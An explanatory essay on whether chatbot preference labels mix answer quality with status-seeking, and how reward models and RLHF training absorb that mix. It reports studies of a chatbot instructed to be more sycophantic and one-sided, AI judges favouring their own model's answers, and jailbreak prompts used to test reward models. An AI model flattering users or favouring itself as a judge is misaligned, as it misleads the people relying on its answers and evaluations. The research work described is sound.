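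Voters mostly agree about ability but disagree about style. Caoui assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, and the estimates imply that, for an average request, practically everyone prefers answers from models with higher test scores. But about 26% of voters dislike longer answers, 40% dislike tables and 47% dislike emojis. How much ability matters depends more on the request than on the voter. For instance, a higher coding score helps a model with coding and mathematics but often hurts it in casual conversation. Style preferences vary more between voters than between requests.

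Caoui says these voters include many researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice small differences that typical users would miss.

Unlike ordinary pairwise labels, LMArena's votes also include the option to reject both answers. If voters' standards rise, they should use it more often, just as Maya handed back her phone when the reference level rose. In English battles, voters rejected both answers 18.8% of the time in 2024 and 11.4% in 2025. The simplest explanation is that answers improved faster than standards rose, although the mix of voters and requests also changed. Even if standards had clearly risen, we wouldn't know whether voters were comparing answers with other answers they had seen or with what other people were getting.

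### Why a taste for tables could be either

Suppose a manager asks for a comparison of three suppliers and votes for the answer with a table. She may find the table easier to read, which is an intrinsic quality preference. Or she may expect it to look professional when she pastes it into a report for her boss, which is a status preference if she wants to look more professional than her colleagues. In Caoui's model, both preferences give tables a positive weight.

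We may not be able to separate quality preferences from status preferences by looking at where a style is popular. Caoui found that voters tend to like complex language in answers about mathematics and coding, and to dislike it in answers to most requests for practical guidance. Concern for usefulness could explain this, because technical terms are precise. But the value of sounding impressive could vary in the same way. A programmer may want to sound expert when she discusses software, but not when she asks how to unblock a sink.

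The large differences between voters aren't conclusive evidence of status preferences either. People who read on phones may dislike wide tables, and people who write reports for a living may like them, without either group caring about status. Knowing which answers voters meant to show to somebody else would help, but LMArena records only what they asked and how they voted. Even that information might not settle the question, since a formal style might win more often in letters because it suits them better.

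The motive matters for estimates of how much people gain from better AI. Caoui calculates that the value an average user got from AI models rose by 38–54%, or about $37–$53 a month, between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models accounted for 61% of that gain, and changes in style accounted for the rest. In practical guidance, style accounted for 44–47% of the gain.

These figures count everything voters like as a benefit. If the taste for style is partly positional, that part of the benefit disappears once everyone's answers have the same style, just as the town of Mayas gained nothing when everyone switched to the better phone.

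### Does flattery win votes?

An answer that opens with "insightful question" may please the person who asked. She might just enjoy the friendly tone, which is a property of the answer itself. But if she likes the implication that most people ask worse questions, her preference is about status.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people want more of this. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before most of the decisions, they discussed the task with a chatbot and told it which way they were leaning. In half of these conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help them feel confident about their leaning and the reasons for it. Participants didn't know about the instruction.

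The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, the difference rose to 59 points, and the chatbot became more flattering in all 30 tasks.

Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could easily be due to chance. For comparison, they rated conversations with GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than those with the older GPT-4o.

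It seems that AI companies can't win much approval by making current chatbots more sycophantic, at least for decisions like these. But the result doesn't show that people dislike flattery. The ordinary chatbot flattered participants in every task, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that its flattery may already have been close to the level people like best. To find out whether flattery had been raising its ratings, they would have needed to test a chatbot that didn't flatter at all.

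The extra instruction also changed two things at once, making the chatbot more flattering and its arguments more one-sided. Participants may have enjoyed the flattery but disliked the one-sidedness, so the ratings may understate the appeal of flattery. They also rated each conversation separately, so we don't know whether they would have chosen a flattering answer over a plain one if they had seen both side by side.

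LMArena voters see answers side by side, and Caoui's estimates suggest that a positive tone has a small effect. With an average voter, an answer with a positive tone would win about 51% of the time against an otherwise identical neutral one. About 45% of voters would prefer the neutral one. Caoui's definition of a positive tone covers other favourable language as well as praise for the user, so the effect of flattery alone could be larger or smaller.

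### Do people pay for style?

Voting is free, so votes may record preferences too weak to affect what people would spend. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 Americans to rate answers from four leading AI models with the model names hidden. The requests were for an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager, and help choosing between two trips. Participants then picked a model and stated how much of a $15 allowance they would give up for premium access to it.

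Karim combined the ratings of prose quality and originality into a seven-point measure of aesthetic quality. Each extra point was associated with an offer 52 cents higher, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −$0.76 to $1.79. Since the average offer was $6.70, the data are consistent with either no premium for style or a fairly large one.

Karim concludes that users expect good writing and won't pay extra for it. But it seems more likely that the offers were a poor measure of what the answers were worth. The measure of function, which combined clarity, tone and conciseness, had no significant link with offers either, so the same reasoning would imply that people don't pay for clear answers. Participants never paid or received anything based on their offers, so Karim treats the offers as close to hypothetical.

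Participants also didn't clearly separate style from function. Those who rated an answer as clear tended to rate its prose highly too, and a single underlying factor explained 63% of the variation in the five ratings. Pairwise labels on the same answers would probably have mixed style and function too.

Karim reports two exceptions. Toward the low end of the range of offers (the 25th percentile), each extra point of aesthetic quality was associated with an offer $2.26 higher, but there was no such link toward the high end. The second exception, which Karim calls a brand premium, is that each extra point was associated with an offer $3.77 higher among participants who picked ChatGPT. However, this group had only about 20 people, and with four models to test, one could easily stand out by chance. The participants also didn't know they had picked ChatGPT, so the premium can't come from the prestige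 of its name.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about status preferences. Nobody else would see which answers participants liked, and two of the three requests were for text they would normally keep private. A weak link between style and payment under these conditions does not rule out a strong preference for prestige in a letter to an employer.

### Social motives for using AI at all

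There is better evidence that social motives affect whether people use AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, normally $60, for their child. Each parent answered four times, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI tools. For a few randomly chosen parents, the answer for the percentage closest to the real one helped determine whether they got the subscription or money.

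Parents offered $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use, and their average offer rose by more than 60% from the lowest case to the highest. If the trend continued down to zero use, other teenagers' use would account for about half of what parents offered in the 80% case.

This comparison needs an exclusion restriction, because parents might take wide use as a sign that the tools are good. In a follow-up experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and told others that 80% did. Both figures came from real surveys. The higher figure didn't significantly change how parents rated the product's quality or whether they wanted to ban it in schools. Learning about quality therefore probably doesn't explain most of the effect, though it could explain a small part.

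In another part of the main experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents about a study in which students who had used AI later did worse on a test without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills and were more likely than other parents to say they would prefer no student to use AI (57%, compared with 44%), but they offered about as much for the subscription. This resembles the town where everyone would have been better off with the worse phone but nobody would switch back alone.

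When parents who supported a ban explained why their own child used AI, they most often said they feared the child would fall behind. This is a positional preference, but it may not be a status preference, since grades affect which universities a child can attend. It is also a preference for using AI rather than for one AI answer over another. Still, a student comparing two AI-written essays may have the same worry and pick the one she expects to get the better grade.

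Concern about status can also discourage people from using AI. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, in which 1,989 respondents judged hypothetical AI products whose features varied at random. The uses were administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Romance attracted the least interest. Making a product free increased interest sharply, but less so for relational uses such as friendship and romance. Ash and colleagues interpret this as a signalling cost, meaning that using such a product reflects badly on a person, whatever its price.

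Respondents also thought other people's interest in these products was higher than the interest they reported themselves, and the gap was larger for the less popular uses. Ash and colleagues infer that stigma makes people understate their own interest, but some respondents may have overestimated everyone else's. If stigma is the reason, status could also affect pairwise labels. A lonely user might pick an affectionate answer in private but reject it if she thought someone at the company would read her choice.

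AI brands differ in reputation, though reputation isn't the same as prestige. Zou asked people which AI assistants they trusted most. Among those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. ChatGPT and Gemini did better among non-users, with 54% and 60% putting them in their top three.

Zou, of the company Profound, concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. But the survey was conducted only once, so people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it. In either case, someone who trusts a brand expects it to handle her data well or give good answers. That is a belief about quality, and it could affect her choice between two named models even if she didn't care about impressing anyone.

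Businesses face a similar choice. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed-source models of the same measured intelligence. Caoui cites research by Nagle and Yue showing that closed-source models still dominate on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Some buyers may be paying for a prestigious name, while others may want reliability, technical support, or to avoid the trouble of switching.

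### The same answer with its source shown or hidden

No published study appears to have measured how much of the preference in pairwise labels comes from status. LMArena voters choose between answers with the model names hidden, while the people in market data know which model they are choosing. The gap between the two doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the people, their needs and what they pay also differ.

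The most direct test would show people the same pair of answers with and without the source. Abel and Johnson ran a similar test, varying whether a short story was labeled as written by a human or an AI. However, their readers judged one story at a time, and may care whether a person wrote it for reasons unrelated to prestige. A test for AI comparison data would have to label answers with the names of AI models.

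LMArena could run such a test by showing a random share of users the models' names before they vote. Suppose a well-known model's answers win 50% of votes against a little-known rival when the names are hidden, and 57% when they are visible. Showing the names would then raise the log-odds of a win by about 0.28. But that increase would include the effect of trust as well as prestige, since a voter who can't check a medical answer may reasonably prefer the company with the better record.

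To separate the two, the site could also make some votes public, as in the careers course. Suppose the well-known model still wins 50% of public votes when the names are hidden, but 62% when they are visible. The names are then worth 0.49 in public, about 0.21 more than in private. Trust in the company's accuracy should be the same in public and in private, so the extra 0.21 would be a reasonable estimate of how much of the name's effect comes from voters' concern for how others see them.

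## What does a reward model learn from labels that mix quality and status?

Suppose a company collects labels from many people like the job applicant, who thinks the plain draft is better but picks the grand one 62% of the time for the sake of her standing. The company trains a reward model on these labels, then uses that model to train the chatbot that writes the letters. The plain draft has quality v = 1.0 and status s = 0, and the grand draft has v = 0.5 and s = 1.0.

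If these choices obey Bradley–Terry and training succeeds, the result by Pukdee and colleagues implies that the reward model learns v + s, which is 1.0 for the plain draft and 1.5 for the grand one. These scores correctly reflect how the raters chose. Whether they cause harm depends on how training uses them and on how valuable the status part is once people start sending the letters.

### From scores to letters

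The standard method looks for the output probabilities that maximize

mean reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new output probabilities from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily it counts. For each request, the solution is

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this formula with the reciprocal of β. It assumes that training finds the true optimum and that the chatbot can learn any mix of outputs, so real training only approximates it.

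With two drafts, we can see where the formula comes from. In this example, the chatbot starts by writing each draft half the time, and β is 0.5. Moving a little probability from the plain draft to the grand one raises the mean reward at a rate of 0.5, the gap between their scores. It also raises the penalty at a rate of β·ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the grand draft's new share. The two rates are equal when ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1, which makes p about 73%. At that share, the mean reward minus the penalty is 1.31. Writing only the grand draft would raise the mean reward to 1.5, but the penalty would be 0.35, leaving 1.15.

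If the company could train on v alone, the plain draft would lead by 0.5 instead, and the grand draft's share would fall to 27%.

| | Share of grand letters | Mean quality | Mean status | Mean of v + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| After training on v + s | 73% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| After training on v alone | 27% | 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.13 |

The figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly. Training on the mixed labels raises the mean reward from 1.25 to 1.37 but lowers mean quality from 0.75 to 0.63. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

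The size of the effect depends on β, the strength of the drift penalty. When β is 1, the chatbot writes the grand draft 62% of the time, exactly as often as raters choose it. When β is 0.1, it writes the grand draft more than 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can greatly change the probability of each response, so a flaw that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the chatbot.

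They also point out that many developers reduce each set of labels to a majority vote before training, treating the minority's votes as noise. Suppose five raters compare the two drafts, each with an independent 62% chance of picking the grand one. The grand draft wins the majority vote 72% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority results would score it 0.95 higher than the other draft, instead of 0.5 higher, and the trained chatbot would write it 87% of the time.

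### What users get once the chatbot is released

If status lasts, the trained chatbot gives the applicant a mean total of 1.37, compared with the 1.13 she would have got from one trained on quality alone. But the labels don't show how long the status part will last or who is worse off because of it.

Suppose the grand draft's appeal comes from a fixed prestige cue, such as formal vocabulary, that impresses people however many others use it. Training makes the cue more common, and it persists as a bias in the chatbot's style. This helps a user who wants to impress somebody. But another user may want a letter only to practise letter writing, and nobody else will read it. The formal vocabulary doesn't raise her status, so she gets a mean quality of 0.63 when she could have had 0.87.

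The status part may instead be an advantage over other people. When the applicant labeled the drafts, she may have pictured her grand letter among plain ones. Once every applicant uses the same chatbot, 73% of the letters are grand. If status is the difference between a letter's prestige and the average, each grand letter is 0.27 ahead and each plain one 0.73 behind, so the average applicant gains no status. Mean quality is 0.63, which is worse than before training. Yet no applicant would switch to a plain letter on her own, because she would gain 0.5 in quality and lose 1.0 in status.

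In a contest, one user's gain is another person's loss, whether or not anyone cares about status. Suppose two equally good candidates apply for one job, and a grand letter beats a plain one 70% of the time. If one candidate has a chatbot write her a grand letter, her chance rises from 50% to 70% and her rival's falls to 30%. If the rival does the same, both are back at 50%, with worse letters. A rival who never uses the chatbot has a lower chance of getting the job, but the company won't learn this from user satisfaction reports because she isn't a customer. The employer may also lose if the letters become a poorer guide to who would do the job well.

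### Why fresh labels don't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with labels kept out of training. In this example, a reward model that ranks the grand draft higher agrees with 62% of those labels, and no model could do better. A reward model that had learned v alone would agree with only 38%, so it would score worse on the test even though it isolates quality.

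Asking people to compare the trained chatbot's letters with the old ones gives a similar result. If identical drafts count as half a win for each side, the chatbot trained on v + s wins 53% of comparisons against its starting version, while a chatbot trained on v would win 47%. In a direct comparison, the chatbot trained on v + s would beat the one trained on v by 56% to 44%, even though its letters are worse.

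The rater in these tests has the same limited information as the raters who supplied the training labels. She sees two drafts but not what other applicants are receiving, so her label can't show that her advantage will vanish or that a rival will lose a job. If she picks a draft partly because she likes a prestige cue, the new label reflects that preference too.

Fresh labels do reveal some related mistakes. A reward model trained mostly on job letters might give a high score to formal vocabulary in answers about unblocking a sink. If raters dislike formal vocabulary in those answers, their labels will conflict with the scores, because the model's estimate of R is wrong. If the comparison term is curved, the average quality of other people's letters would affect choices, so labels collected after a chatbot becomes widely used could also differ from earlier ones. But tastes and requests also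 change over time, so a developer would have trouble telling why the labels had changed.

### When mixing does no harm

If status and quality rank the drafts in the same order, training on their sum still moves the chatbot toward better letters. Suppose the grand draft is also the better one, with a quality of 1.5 against 1.0. The gap in v + s is then 1.5, three times the gap in quality, and training raises the grand draft's share to 95%, compared with 73% when training on quality alone. Adding status here acts like weakening the drift penalty. With any number of drafts ranked this way, mean quality can't fall below its starting level, because probability moves toward drafts that score higher on both quality and status.

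The result still differs from training on quality. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds that two utility functions that rank outputs alike lead to the same trained model without a drift penalty, but generally not with one. With a penalty, the result depends on how far apart the outputs' utilities are as well as on their order. A chatbot might use much of its permitted drift to favor one of two letters of nearly equal quality because it is far more prestigious.

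Mixing also does little harm if status gaps are small compared with quality gaps. If the grand draft's status were 0.1 instead of 1.0, the plain draft would lead by 0.4, and training would raise its share to 69%, compared with 73% for training on quality alone. With a status of 0.4, the plain draft would still lead, but only by 0.1, and training would lose most of its effect, raising the plain draft's share to only 55%.

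That may describe existing data fairly well, because labels from blind comparisons may reflect little status preference. The example's status gap of 1.0, twice the quality gap, is an illustration rather than an estimate.

However, a small preference for status may matter more as chatbots improve. If every draft is excellent, the quality gaps between them shrink, and a modest difference in status can decide which one wins. Each such decision loses little quality, since the losing draft was only slightly better. The more lasting effect would be on style, because many users would receive similar impressive-sounding prose.

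### Raters who want different things

So far every rater has had the same v and s. In practice, some raters care about prestige much more than others, and a reward model's inputs usually don't include the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't among the inputs. The audience a rater imagines for a letter would be another example.

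A reward model trained on labels that mix quality and status provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is each option's average probability of beating the other options. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

Halpern and colleagues prove that ranking options by their best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores is the same as ranking them by how often they win. With these scores, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, because if an option won more often than its score implied, raising the score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings match.

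Counting wins ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, but an answer that includes the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so training makes such answers rarer.

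Strong tastes for status are underweighted in the same way, but they can still reverse a ranking. Suppose three-quarters of raters are like Ruth, who doesn't care about prestige and picks the grand draft 38% of the time. The rest agree with her about quality but value the grand draft's prestige at 3.0, so they pick it 92% of the time. Overall, the grand draft wins 51% of comparisons. The reward model scores it 0.06 higher than the plain draft, although every rater thinks the plain draft is better written and three-quarters usually choose it. Averaging the raters' own gaps in v + s would have given the grand draft a lead of 0.25.

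Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking matches average utility if raters' differences from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for every option. (The distribution must also have a suitable shape, such as a bell curve.) A taste for prestige breaks this condition. Raters who disagree about prestige differ over the grand draft but not the plain one, so the differences are larger for some options than for others. The ranking might still be right, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

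A Borda count can also depend on options that nobody would choose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model trained on these preferences would favour red, though three of the five people prefer blue. If green weren't an option, blue would win. Likewise, whether the plain or the grand letter scores higher could depend on which other drafts the developers included. Halpern and colleagues note that even adding near-copies of an existing answer can change the scores, which matters in practice because chatbots often produce many versions of the same answer.

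Labels that mix quality and status still preserve some rankings. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda theorem to show that if a pair has the same order in every hidden context, the learned scores keep that order. A draft that both Ruth and the most status-conscious rater prefer would therefore score higher. But this again assumes that the model can give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater, because it must use the same weights for all the other comparisons.

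### An experiment with two kinds of label

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters compared a chatbot's answers, to test the effect of hidden context. Raters were asked to pick the more helpful and honest answer in about half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction each label came from.

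The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, another on the harmlessness labels and a third on both. They tested each on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had a safe answer and a harmful one, and they counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
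|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model matched raters' helpfulness judgments almost as often as the model trained for helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. Checking only the helpfulness figure would not have revealed this.

Each label in this dataset followed one instruction, whereas a single click by the applicant can reflect both quality and status. The experiment shows that a single score can hide a conflict between two objectives, but it does not show that status causes such a conflict.

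The researchers also trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers rather than from hidden context. With one version of the method, the proportion was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The lower proportion for the combined labels showed that they were mixed, without any record of the instructions. The method works because the two sets of labels conflict, so it would not detect a taste for prestige that every rater shared.

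### How much do users lose?

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), examines how far average utility can fall when a developer trains one model on labels from people who disagree. It describes the reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's labels. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility that was possible.

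The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow Bradley–Terry. If people pick an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0 about 99% of the time, and each person labels only one pair, then for every training method there are populations in which distortion reaches about 2.5. The worst case gets worse as people choose more consistently, because someone who nearly always picks the answer they prefer reveals less about how strongly they prefer it.

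Gölz and colleagues found that no method does better in the worst case than Nash learning from human feedback. It doesn't use scores, and looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. When people choose very consistently, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's, even without a limit on how far the model can drift. With such a limit, RLHF's worst case can get exponentially worse as choices become more consistent.

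Haghtalab has since co-written a more favourable assessment, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. The paper analyses RLHF with limits on how extreme a reward can be, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Its lay summary focuses on the mismatch between the answers people label and the answers the model was producing before RLHF. A developer who collects labels on the model's own outputs has more control over that mismatch than over how much users disagree.

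Losses on real tastes can also be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured distortion with held-out ratings. When everyone received the same mix of coffees, chosen by Nash learning, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A method that could serve groups differently reduced it to 1.08.

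These measures don't solve the problem of status, because they treat a person's utility as depending only on her own answer. If everyone is like the applicant and there is no limit on drift, giving everyone the grand letter yields the highest measured utility, 1.5 each, and a distortion of exactly 1. But if the status part of that utility is an advantage over others, it disappears when everyone has the same letter, and each person gets only 0.5. Giving everyone the plain letter would give each person 1.0.

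### Biases that researchers have measured

Several recent studies measure social biases in reward models. None measures status preferences, but they show what researchers can learn by examining the models' scores directly.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models favour. Elle used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population of respondents, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle also made a similar comparison with people from more varied backgrounds, using a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots.

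On that second dataset, agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement varied more between models than between groups. This may be partly because some models spread their scores more widely, which pushes the resulting percentages toward 0 and 100. But the models tended to match the same groups best. In the opinion surveys, the models' rankings of the groups by agreement had an average correlation of 0.67, and the differences between groups were too large to be due to chance.

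The models' scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. This is the opposite of what one might expect if reward models had learned to favor prestigious people's opinions. But a reward model could still favor a prestigious writing style, for example by giving extra points for academic vocabulary, even if its scores matched the political views of people with little education.

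An overall score can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* and examined five leading ones in detail. In one test, a model scored two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. The leading models tended to prefer the contradicting continuation when the subject was race or religion, and the stereotypical one when it was gender or profession. These biases partly cancelled when averaged over all subjects, which made some models look neutral.

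Across 24 models, scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). A general benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to any particular bias, and that could easily include a bias toward prestige.

A bias in a reward model does not necessarily come from its raters. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies, each with at least 128,000 entries, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed substantially between models trained for similar purposes, sometimes even between models from the same developer. Compared with internet users who had voted on pairs of concepts, people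 and things, the models overvalued common words. They also gave low scores to words for some identity groups, including gay and Jewish people. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be an unintended result of training the models to avoid harmful answers, which often contain such words.

Low scores for a group's name concern the standing of the people mentioned in an answer, whereas a status preference concerns the standing of the person who chooses the answer. Researchers could look for status preferences by adapting another of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence and records how the score changes. For example, changing only the university's name in a cover letter would show how much a reward model favours a famous university, but not whether the raters' concern for status caused this.

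## Can reward models be trained to separate the two, and should status be removed?

Suppose the company that trained its chatbot on v + s now wants to train on v alone. It can't tell from its existing labels how much of each score to remove, so it needs either new data or an assumption.

### Controlling for style

The cheapest method uses the labels the company already has. The company measures some features of each answer, such as its length or the amount of bold text, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

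log-odds that A wins = R(A) − R(B) + γ·(style of A − style of B)

It estimates the weight γ together with the scores, then uses R alone. This measures how much more often a style wins when the model's other terms are equal for both answers, but not why raters like the style.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried this on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like LMArena. If two answers were otherwise equal, one that exceeded its rival in bold text by a standard deviation more than usual would win about 54% of the time. Adding controls for length and vocabulary reduced that to just under 53%. The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 AI models by at least ten places in the ranking.

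For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, the score's correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking and 0.64 with the fully adjusted one. The correlation should have risen if the controls had removed bias and left quality. But the difference could be due to chance, and Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that their data don't show which ranking is more accurate.

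It is also unclear which features to control for. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models trained to predict human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting. In the French votes, bold text had a slightly larger weight than length, but the two weights are hard to separate because longer answers tend to contain more bold text.

When a feature carries both quality and status, controlling for it removes both. Suppose 80% of confident answers to medical questions are right, compared with 60% of hesitant ones. Raters add 2.0 to an answer's score for being right. They also add 0.3 for a confident tone, because they want to sound sure of themselves when they repeat the advice. On average, confident answers score 0.7 higher, of which 0.4 comes from accuracy and 0.3 from status.

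A developer who measures tone but not accuracy might subtract 0.7 from every confident answer. This removes the effect of status, but also the 0.4 that confident answers gained by being right more often. If two answers are both right, the confident one then scores 0.4 lower than the hedged one, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to hedge without reason.

The developer could instead compare only equally accurate answers, and would then find a gap of 0.3. But someone has to check the accuracy, and status might not explain the whole gap, since people may find firm advice easier to follow.

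Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) met the same problem with length in *JudgmentBench*. They had practising lawyers compare AI-written legal documents of deliberately different quality, and the better documents were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, they rewrote the worse document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. They don't call this a bias, because a thorough legal analysis may have to be long.

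### Labels from two conditions

The company could get better evidence by running an experiment like the one in the careers course. It would tell a random half of its raters that other people will see their choices. It would then train a reward model to give each answer two numbers, v and s, and to predict private choices from v and public choices from v + s. The company would then train the chatbot on v.

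In the careers course, the formal letter scored 0.41 higher than the other letter in public and 0.20 lower in private. If the chatbot initially writes each letter half the time and β is 0.5, training on the public scores would raise the formal letter's share to 69%, and training on the private scores would lower it to 40%.

The company wouldn't need to collect every label twice. If a few thousand comparisons showed that formal vocabulary is worth 0.6 more in public, the company could apply that figure to the rest of its data. But the figure might hold for cover letters and not for recipes, so the experiment would have to cover each kind of request.

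As in the careers course, this works only if the audience changes nothing but status. Any status that raters enjoy in private stays in v.

Hiding and showing the names of the AI models is a similar experiment, but hiding a name doesn't hide the model's style. Developers use AI judges in place of people to compare answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight of these judges on medical answers and found that they favoured answers from their own model even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this self-preference by only about 8%. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

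In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), one judge, Claude, picked its own answers 46.7% of the time without names and 60% with them. The only statistically clear change in the medical study was smaller and in the opposite direction, with a Claude model favouring itself less when it saw the names. The effect of names on AI judges therefore seems to vary between studies, and it is weak evidence of how prestige affects human raters.

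The 2025 study also put false names on answers, for example presenting Gemini's answers as Claude's. With human raters, such swaps would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text. But the company would have to deceive its raters, and raters who regularly use the models might recognise their styles and stop believing the names.

### Using differences between raters

A developer that knows which rater gave each label can let the reward vary between raters. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and the method estimates how much each rater favours it. A label then changes the chatbot less if the rater picked the answer her estimated bias favours, and more if she picked against that bias.

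One test of the method used simulated raters who favoured answers signed with names suggesting a particular gender and race. Before training, the chatbot used the favoured and unfavoured names equally. After ordinary DPO, it used the favoured ones 96% of the time. The new method removed 81–95% of that shift. With labels from 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added to answers.

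But Ferrara and colleagues also prove that labels determine only how raters' biases differ, so if all the raters share a taste, we can't tell from the labels how much of it is bias.

The company's assumption about Ruth and Maya, for example, changes what its chatbot writes. If the company treats Ruth as unbiased, the grand draft trails by 0.5 in quality, and training lowers its share from 50% to 27% (again with a β of 0.5). If it treats Maya as unbiased, the grand draft leads by 0.5 and its share rises to 73%. By default, BA-DPO keeps the chatbot's use of the attribute where it was before training, which is 50% here.

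Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision". Their default is cautious, but it discards any quality that the attribute adds for everyone. If all the raters prefer numbered steps because they make instructions easier to follow, the method treats that preference as a bias too.

Representing each rater's bias with a single number also assumes that it stays the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether the conditions of annotation change a rater's state and therefore her labels. A company could record conditions such as whether the rater wrote the request herself and whether she plans to send the answer to anyone, and give them to the reward model as inputs. It could then use the model to predict the score an answer would get from a rater who plans to keep it to herself.

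This would make visible some of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. But the conditions may affect more than status unless the company assigned them at random. Someone who plans to send a letter will probably read it more carefully and may notice mistakes that other raters miss.

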